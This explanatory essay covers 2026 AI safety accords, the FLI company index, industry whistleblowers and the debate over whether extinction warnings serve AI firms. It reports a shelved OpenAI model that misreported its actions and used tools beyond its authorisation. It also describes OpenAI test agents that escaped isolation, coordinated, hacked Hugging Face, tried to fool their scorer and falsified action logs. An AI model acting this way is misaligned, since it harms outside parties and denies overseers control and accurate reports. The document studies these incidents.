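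The main American developers signed the accord together, so none of them can excuse itself by saying that the others made no promise. But the accord contains no penalty for breaking it. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, quote Trump calling it "morally binding". In the two-company race described earlier, this is like both companies agreeing to slow down when neither faces a new penalty for racing.

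The accord does not commit the companies to slowing down. In the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), they promise to fix the problems they find, but they are not required to hold a model back, whatever its test results. The dangers it lists are cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems, so an auditor could follow the accord fully and still approve a model that discriminates against job applicants.

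### The model OpenAI shelved

The day before the accord, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had improved in some ways, such as giving up less often on hard tasks. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that the model sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done, and tried to use outside tools even when this could be unsafe. In Rai's report *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026), Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done.

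The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, disrupted the company's plans to build the model into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* calls this a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds. The disruption was probably modest, though. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two further models the week before, so its customers already had something new. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November.

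OpenAI also had commercial reasons for holding the model back. An assistant that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a bad product, and a company that sold it might lose customers or face lawsuits. A model that worked well for customers and endangered only other people would be a harder test of restraint.

Outsiders could not check much. Jain told *The Wall Street Journal* that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but the newspaper did not identify them. A company that shelves a release can also still use the model internally, where long-term researchers fear that AI will help to build its successors. Anthropic has gone further. According to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Amodei wrote in November that the company had restricted its own employees' use of a new model while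 it strengthened monitoring.

OpenAI did well on competition, since it acted alone while its rivals were free to take its customers. This is the clearest example of restraint among the three cases, and also the one in which the company had promised the public least. OpenAI itself set the standard that Astra missed, and could change it next time.

### A report card from a campaigning institute

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) grades companies twice a year, partly to make up for this shortage of outside checks. Its July 2026 index covered nine developers and 37 indicators in six areas. Staff gathered public evidence up to 3 June and sent the companies a survey, which five of the nine answered. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in each area they knew about, weighing the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

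| Company | Overall grade (score out of 4.3) | Current harms | Existential safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D- | F |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | C- | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D- | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F |

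The weakest area was existential safety, which covers a company's plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The reviewers found that even the top three companies had no explicit strategy and scored above the rest mostly for their research and their support of outside researchers. One reviewer criticised the research, arguing that looking inside a model for signs of trouble can detect a problem without preventing it. A reviewer also pointed out that some of the largest harms so far, including suicides, involved models that were arguably too compliant and flattering towards their users.

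The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause. OpenAI's framework, for example, lets the company adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do. One reviewer blamed Anthropic's retreat for undermining such frameworks everywhere. If each company relaxes its rules when another does, they will all end up following the standard of the least careful developer.

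The institute takes a side in the argument it is judging. It has campaigned for years for drastic action on catastrophic AI risk, and it says openly that it wants the index to put pressure on companies' reputations. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that several of the reviewers share the institute's concerns. Stuart Russell has warned of extinction for years, and David Krueger initiated a well-known 2023 statement on the subject. Sneha Revanur runs Encode, which campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring. The institute says it chose people without conflicts of interest. That may be true of their finances, but several have publicly taken sides.

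Two of the 37 indicators also reward cooperation with the institute. One records whether a company answered the institute's survey, and the other whether it endorsed the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, which the institute organised. A company that doesn't endorse the call because it thinks superintelligence can be built safely will lose credit.

Mistral, which came last, objected that the method penalises developers who publish their models' weights. It told Axios that its customers can build in the controls they need, and that it is also risky for a few companies to decide in private what is safe for everyone. Near-term researchers could object to the section on current harms, which relies heavily on benchmarks and, as the institute admits, leaves out environmental harm and the concentration of power. None of its nine indicators covers the pay or treatment of data workers.

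The letter grades are therefore best read as the opinion of a well-informed panel that leans towards the long-term group. The facts behind them are more reliable, since anyone can check whether a company has deleted a pledge. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside companies. His claim has some support, since five of the nine companies responded after almost no interest at the start, but answering a survey is much easier than keeping a promise to pause.

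### How internal critics fared

Outsiders learn most of what they know about a company's conduct from the company or its employees. How it treats employees who object is therefore part of the evidence for judging its promises.

Timnit Gebru was co-leading Google's ethical AI team in 2020 when she and several colleagues wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. The paper warned that large language models used a great deal of energy, learned prejudice from text that nobody had properly examined, and produced fluent language that readers could mistake for understanding. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names. She asked Google to explain its review and said she would arrange a date to leave if it did not meet her conditions. Google replied that it accepted her resignation immediately, but Gebru says it fired her.

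Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, said the paper had ignored relevant research. Thousands of Google employees and outside academics signed a letter of protest, and Pichai apologised for the distress without saying that the company had been wrong. Two months later Google fired Margaret Mitchell, who had led the team with Gebru, for moving company files out of its systems. She had been looking for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. The paper came out at the FAccT conference in March 2021 and became one of the best-known works in the field, but Google later built much larger models.

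The next dispute was over whether former employees could criticise OpenAI. In May 2024 reporters revealed that the company had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to do so, under threat of losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly, had refused to sign, although by his account the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI apologised and released former employees from the agreements.

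In June, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, but that many of the dangers of AI are not yet illegal. They asked companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism, to let staff report risks anonymously to boards and regulators, to support open criticism, and not to punish people who go public after other channels fail. Bengio, Hinton and Russell endorsed the letter.

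Anthropic's February policy bars agreements that would stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public, and California's 2025 AI safety law protects some whistleblowers. But the reviewers for the FLI index found that only two of the nine developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, had published a whistleblowing policy. Even the best policies scored at or near zero on some measures, such as how the company would investigate a complaint. The reviewers also criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a critic. A right to raise "safety concerns" might not have covered Gebru's complaints about energy use and biased data.

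Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He objected that both companies were racing towards self-improving AI and cared more about beating each other than about safety. According to the Associated Press, his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. His former colleagues were also receptive. One Anthropic employee wrote, "Jacob took the group chat public," in a message quoted in a New York Times article that The Irish Times republished.

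Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon the next day and promised a bill to pause AI development. That Saturday, Amodei published his essay calling for slower progress, and Sam Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis supported it. Coxon's resignation probably sped up a change that was already under way. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* reports that more than 1,100 staff at leading developers had already signed the July petition on pacing development, and that OpenAI's chief scientist had called the world unprepared the day before Coxon resigned. OpenAI's models had also broken out of a test environment that summer and attacked another company. In November, Coxon spoke at a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters, where more than a hundred people demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement.

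David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left by early October and called the company's culture "broken" (Digital Market Reports, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, 2026). His criticism is more awkward than Coxon's for anyone who relies on such reports, because he was in charge of them. OpenAI answered that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to. It had shelved Astra only days earlier, which gives that answer some support, but outsiders can't learn much about a company's culture from a good decision about one model.

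Google's leaders forced Gebru out and rejected her argument, while the heads of the companies Coxon attacked said publicly within a week that they agreed with much of his. The six years in between and the protections that the 2024 signatories won may partly explain the difference. The difference also reflects what each critic wanted. Gebru's paper questioned whether Google should build ever larger language models, and if she was right, the company had to change its plans at once. Altman and Amodei could agree that everyone should slow down together and continue their work until everyone did. Some sceptics therefore suspect marketing or an attempt at regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules meant to restrain them. Coxon denied that his warning was a "marketing stunt".

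In October 2026 Brian Merchant, a journalist who has written a history of the Luddites, complained that some defectors get far less attention than others. Ed Newton-Rex, for example, resigned from the image and music company Stability AI in 2023 because it trained its models on artists' work without their consent, and his departure drew far less attention than Coxon's. A warning that everyone may die is naturally bigger news than a copyright dispute, and near-term critics can also make headlines around the world, as Gebru did. But attention affects how politicians respond. Sanders answered Coxon within a day, while people who leave over labour or discrimination rarely prompt a bill in Congress.

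### Leaving or staying

In an essay of 8 October, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave. The case for leaving is that frontier AI developers need skilled researchers, who are scarce, and that respected safety staff make a company look responsible, which helps it to recruit, raise money and reassure legislators. Working at these companies can also affect researchers' judgement, as Shaya Zarkesh found at Anthropic.

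Those who stay reply that the companies need employees who care about safety. OpenAI's staff found the faults in Astra, and people who didn't care might have looked less hard or kept quiet. Employees also see models months before anyone else. Evan Hubinger still leads alignment research at Anthropic despite his warning about extinction. If he resigned, Anthropic would keep building models, and his successor might be worse at the job.

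That reply is stronger for some jobs than for others. A researcher who tests models for deception can reasonably say that the work would suffer without them. One who makes models more capable mostly adds to the speed they say they fear, unless they use their position to change what the company does. In September Pamela Mishkin, formerly of OpenAI, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers hold their companies to safety commitments. She asked those who remained to consider "how to use your leverage in staying". Their leverage comes largely from the possibility that they will leave, so Bengio's call may give more leverage to those who stay.

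In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it removed that promise from its principles in 2025. The FLI index describes the same change across the industry, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also relaxing earlier bans on military work. The protest and resignations did restrain Google, but the restraint lasted only until competitors were seeking defence contracts.

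Near-term researchers often doubt that leaving a company is enough to make a researcher independent, because technology companies also fund research elsewhere. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. They examined AI faculty at four leading universities and found that more than half of those whose funding they could trace had taken money from large technology companies. This does not prove that anyone changed a result. A funder can still influence a field by choosing which questions to pay for, and researchers who hope for another grant may avoid the subjects most likely to offend it.

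Companies can influence their own researchers more directly. Soon after Gebru's departure, Reuters reported that Google had introduced an extra review for papers on sensitive topics and had told some authors to "strike a positive tone". To avoid such influence, the AI Now Institute refuses corporate money and Gebru built DAIR outside the industry. The long-term group's outside tests have the same problem. The index's reviewers noted that Google DeepMind and OpenAI offer to pay some of the evaluators who examine their models before release, and that other developers disclose little about whether their evaluators are free to publish their findings.

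## Whether warnings of extinction serve the companies

Dario Amodei and Sam Altman echoed Jacob Coxon's warning so quickly that some near-term researchers grew suspicious of it. Businesses rarely say that their product might kill everyone, so these critics looked for what the companies stood to gain.

Their suspicion combines three claims, and a critic could be right about one of them and wrong about the others:

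- Companies warn of catastrophe to promote themselves and raise money (the marketing charge).
- The warnings take attention, money or law-making away from the harms AI causes now (the distraction argument).
- Fear of catastrophe produces rules that the companies shape and that suit them (regulatory capture).

Testing the claim that the warnings are marketing requires evidence of what executives believe and what they gain from the warnings. The warnings could be a distraction even if every executive were sincere, because that depends on how other people react. Evidence of regulatory capture has to come from the rules and from who wrote them.

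### What the companies gain from fear

Timnit Gebru told Duran in November 2026 that the companies use these warnings to imply that AI will bring utopia if "the good guys" control it and an apocalypse if they don't. She thinks executives were already intensifying this talk because OpenAI and Anthropic wanted defence contracts and were preparing to sell shares to the public.

Gary Marcus, an academic known for criticising AI hype, made a related charge in June, soon after both companies announced preliminary filings for a stock-market listing. He told reporters that their talk of a possible slowdown came across as "pre-IPO marketing" meant to address a public backlash, according to Daily Sabah. The marketing he describes makes the company look responsible, rather than making its product look powerful as in Gebru's account.

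Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded the AI Now Institute and is now president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, thinks warnings of extinction can serve AI companies even when they are sincere. In a 2023 interview, futurezone's *Eine KI, die die Menschheit ausrottet*, she said that some of the people giving these warnings might believe them, but that they still fed an advertising machine by making AI look more powerful. El Mostrador's *Meredith Whittaker* (2026) reports her saying in October that the fear of AI turning on humanity has no scientific basis.

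Even if the warnings work as advertising, they have also caused problems for the companies. The technology newsletter Big Technology argued in September that politicians were using the warnings to call for hearings and pauses on data centres, and that the warnings could damage both companies' listings when they needed to grow quickly to justify their valuations. In *AI Could Be Dangerous*, Adam Kinzinger, a former Republican congressman who distrusts the executives, also traces much of the backlash against data centres to two years of frightening talk from the industry. He thinks the talk was commercially useful too, because it gave investors the message that they must not miss the boom.

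A slowdown might also save the companies money. Wimbish and Dayen (2026) suggest in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* that how fast Anthropic and OpenAI spend their investors' money could explain the call to slow down better than safety does. A company that slows alone may lose customers, but if all its rivals slow too, each can spend less on computing without falling behind. The evidence from share prices is mixed. Lennard (2026) acknowledges in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that AI stocks fell during the September warnings, but Anthropic's shares rose in November on the day it delayed a model.

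There is better evidence about what people in the industry believe. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic answered Coxon's post with "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", in a message reproduced in Shultz (2026), *The AI Industry and Its Allies Aren’t Serious About Slowing Down*. Daniel Kokotajlo was prepared to lose most of his family's wealth to keep his right to criticise OpenAI. Even Gebru's recollections suggest that the fear is older than the products. In 2015, when Elon Musk had no chatbot to sell, she asked him why he worried about AI when climate change was the existential risk, and he replied that climate change would not kill every human but AI could.

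Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has no obvious reason to flatter the companies. He said in Democracy Now!'s *Should U.N. Help Set Global AI Rules?* (2026) that there were plenty of reasons to be cynical about their chief executives, but that he thought they sincerely feared losing control of the technology.

An executive can sincerely hold a belief for years and still mention it most often when it helps. Shaya Zarkesh thought that belief and self-interest had reinforced each other at Anthropic. Marketing is therefore a poor explanation for why people in the industry fear extinction, but a more plausible one for when and how their employers voice that fear.

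Even the weaker charge needs to be one that evidence could disprove. Gebru told Duran that the companies were talking up the danger because of their upcoming share sales, but also that they were now using the danger as "an excuse not to IPO". If selling shares and not selling them both count as signs of marketing, no decision about a listing could count against the charge. Anthropic had in fact published its prospectus ten days before the interview appeared.

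Critics of AI companies can also gain from publicity. Big Technology points out that they can get podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with campaign groups, but adds that this doesn't invalidate what they say. Gebru had recently finished a book when she spoke to Duran, but that isn't a good reason to ignore her either.

### The distraction argument

Lennard argues that, whatever the executives believe, talk of extinction is a convenient way to avoid dealing with harms that AI already causes, and that the September warnings came just as opposition was growing to data centres and to AI in classrooms. Gebru was making the argument by May 2023, when she told Pringle (2023) that such talk was "extremely distracting" and drew attention from real harms.

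In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI companies with cigarette makers. In December 1953, tobacco executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to respond to the evidence against smoking by calling for more research. He argues that AI companies instead flood the debate with possible future risks. The evidence of intent is weaker for AI companies. Lawsuits eventually forced tobacco companies to release internal papers showing what their executives knew, while the case against AI companies rests mostly on their public statements.

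Critics often fear that warnings of extinction draw attention away from military uses of AI. Whittaker cites an alleged incident, reported by CNN, in which a chatbot used by American intelligence invented information about a Chinese ship carrying nuclear material, and the United States prepared a military response. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, similarly complains in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026) that armed forces already use AI systems to kill people while the public debate returns to existential risk. Whittaker's example would worry many long-term researchers too, since a war between nuclear powers would be a catastrophe.

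The distraction argument requires talk of extinction to cause something that then draws people away from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the supposed effects one at a time, including increased hype and investment. It suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the resulting rush made people worry about extinction. The paper finds the complaint about technology executives more plausible, because those who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could well divert attention from current harms.

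Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about extinction makes people less worried about AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. The samples were balanced for ideology and gender.

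Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that only the content would differ. In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with short introductory texts, about AI as an existential threat. A second group read about immediate risks, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

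The extinction headlines did make people more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their effects on ratings of immediate harms were less consistent:

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause them | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
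| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A low p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce a change this large. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values because they were testing many hypotheses, and some would look significant by luck.

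The distraction argument predicts decreases, but six of the seven changes are increases, although only one is clearly distinguishable from chance. The seventh, a fall in perceived impact in May, just missed statistical significance. It is the study's best evidence for distraction, but it did not recur in the larger June experiment. In June, people also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

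These results are strong evidence against the idea that frightening people about the future makes them forget the present. They are much weaker evidence about institutions. A survey respondent can rate both dangers as serious, but a legislative committee with time for only one hearing has to choose between them. Five headlines are also far less exposure than years of coverage. Hoes drew a modest conclusion in a University of Zurich statement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the research, likewise treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions.

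There is some evidence on those questions, but it is patchy. Shultz writes in the press that, in the week Coxon resigned, The Intercept had just reported on the Pentagon's contracts with AI companies, and The American Prospect on a system Anthropic was building to monitor activists who oppose rapid AI development. He says Coxon's posts and a mathematical breakthrough crowded out both stories. This looks like real distraction, but the breakthrough contributed to it, and any big story crowds out others for a few days.

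The funding record is more reassuring, because grants from the Ford Foundation, a major supporter of near-term groups, make a collapse in funding look unlikely. In 2021 the foundation gave Gebru's institute $1 million over three years, and in August 2023, months after extinction had become front-page news, it gave another $1.1 million over two years. Its support for the Algorithmic Justice League, which Joy Buolamwini founded, rose from $570,000 over five years to $1.33 million over three. These grants don't show what the groups would have received if nobody had mentioned extinction.

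Governments have sometimes addressed present harms alongside extreme risks and sometimes neglected them. In October 2023, five months after hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, President Biden issued an executive order that also dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. At Britain's AI Safety Summit a few days later, three of the four discussions of risk covered extreme dangers, and the fourth covered democracy, rights and fairness. The 2026 White House accord omits discrimination from its list of dangers. Governments seem most likely to leave out present harms when they negotiate directly with the developers.

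President Trump, who regards the danger of extinction as a hoax, revoked Biden's order in January 2025, so fear of extinction did not remove the order's protections. The warnings of 2026 did not make voters forget local grievances either. On 3 November, eight weeks after Coxon resigned, Americans voted against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure on the subject, and Duran described the midterm elections as "a crushing blow" to Silicon Valley's dreams of dominance.

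### How fear could shape the rules

Companies that help write rules have captured them only if the rules serve the companies better than they serve the public. Critics of the AI industry say this could happen if the rules are too burdensome for small companies or too lenient on large ones.

Townhall's *What's Really Behind the Call to Regulate AI* (2026) argues from the political right that licences, mandatory evaluations and approved auditors create fixed costs that large companies can absorb and start-ups can't, though it grants that the companies' fears may be sincere. For example, a hypothetical $5 million compliance bill would be 0.05% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion a year, and half of revenue for one that earns $10 million. The investor Steve Eisman thinks the warnings are intended to create this advantage. Asianet Newsable quotes him as saying that AI companies have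 no "moats", or barriers against competitors, and are "trying to manufacture a crisis that will create regulation". Legislators can avoid much of the burden on start-ups by exempting small developers.

In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), an interview broadcast two days after the White House accord, Timnit Gebru said that "what is actually happening is regulatory capture". She accused Musk, Altman and Amodei of marketing their systems as superintelligent when they should be discussing how faulty and unreliable the systems are. She thinks they are lobbying for "self-policing and self-regulation" so that nobody holds them liable under existing laws. Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, says public fear has made it untenable for the companies to oppose all regulation, so their next best move is to put themselves "in the driver's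 seat".

The computer scientist Talia Ringer (2026) argues in *AI Company Leaders Capitalize on Fear to Lobby for Regulations* that companies can avoid blame by presenting their tools as powerful enough to harm people of their own accord, which "launders responsibility" to the tools. Ringer first discusses a declaration by 27 winners of the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics. Its title mentions a "misalignment of AI", but its text is about companies that use famous open problems to show off and rush out their results. Ringer also discusses the OpenAI agents that escaped from a test in July and hacked into the company Hugging Face. OpenAI built the agents and designed the test, so Ringer wants people to hold OpenAI responsible for the break-in.

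How people describe such an incident could affect the law. A court that sees careless testing can award damages under existing rules, but a legislature that sees the first sign of a new kind of danger may decide it needs new rules, which the company can then offer to help write. Still, the agents' behaviour matters in its own right, because nobody at OpenAI told them to attack Hugging Face. Long-term researchers also tend to blame the developers. Coxon, for example, accused two companies by name of acting irresponsibly.

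A critic alleging capture would have to show that the companies influenced particular provisions, and that those provisions protect the public less well than a realistic alternative would. The evidence fits Gebru's version better than Eisman's. Conrad Stosz used to run the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal agency that tests frontier models. He told the Los Angeles Times that the companies wanted to set their own auditing terms and choose their own evaluators, and were not asking for more oversight from the agency.

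California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on catastrophic risks, gave the companies an earlier chance to accept outside control. The Nation (2024) reported that none of the major AI companies supported it, even though the leaders of some had warned of extinction, and that Google and Meta opposed it especially strongly. Anthropic later said that the benefits of an amended version probably outweighed its costs, but the governor vetoed the bill. Companies trying to manufacture a crisis to get strict regulation would presumably have been keener on the bill. In October 2026 a bill Anthropic had drafted leaked and drew similar complaints, this time from long-term researchers. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #191*, called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

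Kokotajlo's criticism shows that someone can accuse the companies of regulatory capture and still believe the danger is real. He fears extinction as much as Coxon does, and told the Los Angeles Times that the companies' talk was a way to "dissipate and redirect" the political will that had built up. If AI could kill everyone, it is even more worrying for the companies to write their own rules.

### Awkward allies

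Long-term researchers reply that dismissing the danger as hype also serves companies, particularly those that want no new rules. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, has blamed calls for a slowdown on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". A reporter said in a PBS interview carried by TPT that Sacks also calls the warnings regulatory capture. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #170*, he and others stopped a planned executive order on AI in May 2026, leaving the federal government without a consistent policy.

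Near-term researchers have produced some of the best support for this reply. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) catalogues how the industry and governments weaken oversight. The three justifications it found most often were that regulation stifles innovation, that regulation is red tape and that the national interest requires a light touch, and none of these mentions extinction. Companies evidently find it useful to argue that AI needs few rules, whether or not they also benefit from describing it as terrifying.

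Some powerful people make part of the same case as Gebru and Whittaker. Trump has called the talk of risks to humanity a hoax designed to help China. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia would sell fewer chips in a slowdown, says there has been too much alarmism and that safety is "an engineering problem, not a legal one". Mark Zuckerberg says competition and liability already give developers enough reason to be careful. His argument somewhat resembles Gebru's appeal to existing law, but she wants the law to restrain companies she thinks are escaping it, while he uses it to argue against a coordinated slowdown.

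Long-term researchers have the opposite problem, because the executives who most publicly agree with them are building the systems these researchers fear. Bourgon welcomes the agreement, while Kokotajlo is suspicious of it. Opponents also use the association against the whole group. In October, Mowshowitz complained in *AI #189* that the main response to growing concern about AI was to attack anyone connected with AI safety, above all effective altruists. Such personal attacks can sound like criticism of a documented conflict of interest, but only a documented conflict is a reason to check the company's proposals more closely.

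The interests of people who support or dismiss a warning are poor evidence about whether it is true. Huang would profit from dismissing the danger even if it were real, and Altman might profit from a false warning. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor avoid this problem by accepting that the warnings are sincere but arguing that they are wrong.

Critics can also cite the companies' own warnings as a reason to regulate them. In August 2026, after several AI companies published an open letter asking the government to act urgently, a campaigner named Branch told Common Dreams that a threat that serious was also "serious enough to demand binding rules, independent oversight, and accountability" from the companies creating it. Near-term researchers who don't believe the extinction warnings can make this demand, as can long-term researchers who haven't decided whether Altman and Amodei are sincere.

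## What counts as evidence of danger

Whatever the companies' motives for warning of catastrophe, near-term and long-term researchers disagree about what evidence would show that AI could cause one.

### Documented harm and the first failure

Near-term researchers usually start with documented harm. Their best-known studies counted the errors made by face-analysis programs and a hospital algorithm, then compared which people those errors harmed. Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, writes that for a sceptic, a conference on the threats from AGI is like a service in someone else's church. Like the near-term researchers, he looks at the present, judging systems by what they can do and how people use them rather than by how people imagine using them one day.

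Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, asks for more evidence of danger than a record of past harm. In *WIRED* on 10 November 2026, she distinguished real concerns about AI safety from claims of extinction, which she considers unsubstantiated. According to the AI Now Institute, she also pointed out that risk assessment is already a field with rigorous standards and methods.

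Before a nuclear plant opens, engineers list the ways its cooling could fail, estimate from test records how often each part breaks, and combine the figures. If a pump and its backup each fail to start once in 100 attempts, they should fail together about once in 10,000, unless something such as a flood disables both. The regulator then decides whether the total risk is low enough.

Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, sets out a simple version of this method:

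R = H × E × V

Here R is the risk, H is the probability of the hazard, E is the value of what is exposed to it, and V is how vulnerable that thing is. If a town has a 1% chance of flooding each year, the houses in the water's path are worth $10 million and a flood would destroy 30% of their value, the expected loss is $30,000 a year. Benthall complains that in warnings of extinction the hazard is just "AI", which is too vague to assign a probability. Fortune (2026) made a similar complaint about Jacob Coxon's resignation post, which did not name any project that a regulator could shut down. Coxon has partly conceded the point. Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* quotes him as saying that he needs to work on explaining how AI would end humanity, but that specific scenarios are very difficult to convey.

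Long-term researchers think it is unsafe to wait for documented harm when the first failure could leave nobody alive to learn from it. People can correct almost any other mistake after they notice it. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2016 agenda on AI accidents, had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and developers to make it safe. In September 2026 he said he now saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

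The argument holds even if extinction is unlikely. A precaution that costs C and would prevent a loss of L is worth taking whenever the probability of that loss is greater than C/L. If the loss is 1,000 times the cost, any probability above 0.1% is enough, which is far below what scientists would call proof.

This reasoning can justify too much. Benthall notes that the exposure could include every human life until the Sun burns out. With a loss that large, the threshold falls almost to zero, and any imaginable disaster would justify nearly any sacrifice. Long-term researchers therefore need some reason to think this particular disaster has more than a negligible chance of happening. They look for it in experiments on current models, in incidents, and in arguments about how more capable systems would behave.

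The two standards are fairly close, because a nuclear regulator also makes the operator show that a plant is safe before anyone has died. They lead to different conclusions when nobody can produce failure rates. Engineers can estimate a pump's failure rate from thousands of similar pumps, but a new model has no such record and may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Khlaaf concludes from the missing figures that the claim of extinction is unsubstantiated, whereas a long-term researcher is more likely to conclude that nobody should run the model yet.

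### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. It ran them as agents that were supposed to work separately in an isolated environment, without internet access. The agents got out, began to cooperate and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 700 agents attacked the company over six days, and about 1,200 exchanged messages, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), which cites an investigation by METR.

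The damage was small. Hugging Face's first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal data and several credentials, but no sign that anyone had tampered with its public models. When Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, it did not know whose agents were responsible. Four days later, OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests.

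In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the incident, reports that the agents had already worked out how to get the answers to their tasks by cheating. She had assumed that they attacked Hugging Face to steal those answers. The agents' messages to each other show that they expected the automated scorer to check their methods as well, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for ways to fool it. They also experimented with falsifying records of their actions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that its scorer did not make the check they were trying to evade, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

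Many long-term researchers read the incident as a warning of lost control. Theo Bearman of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Common Dreams that it was a "quintessential warning shot", and OpenAI used the same phrase. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, wrote that AI developers had long expected something like this and that the best scientists still did not know how to prevent it. The earlier predictions give this reading some support. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) reports that safety researchers had warned of such incidents for years while others dismissed the idea as hypothetical or alarmist. Cheating to get a better score was also one of the five problems in the 2016 agenda.

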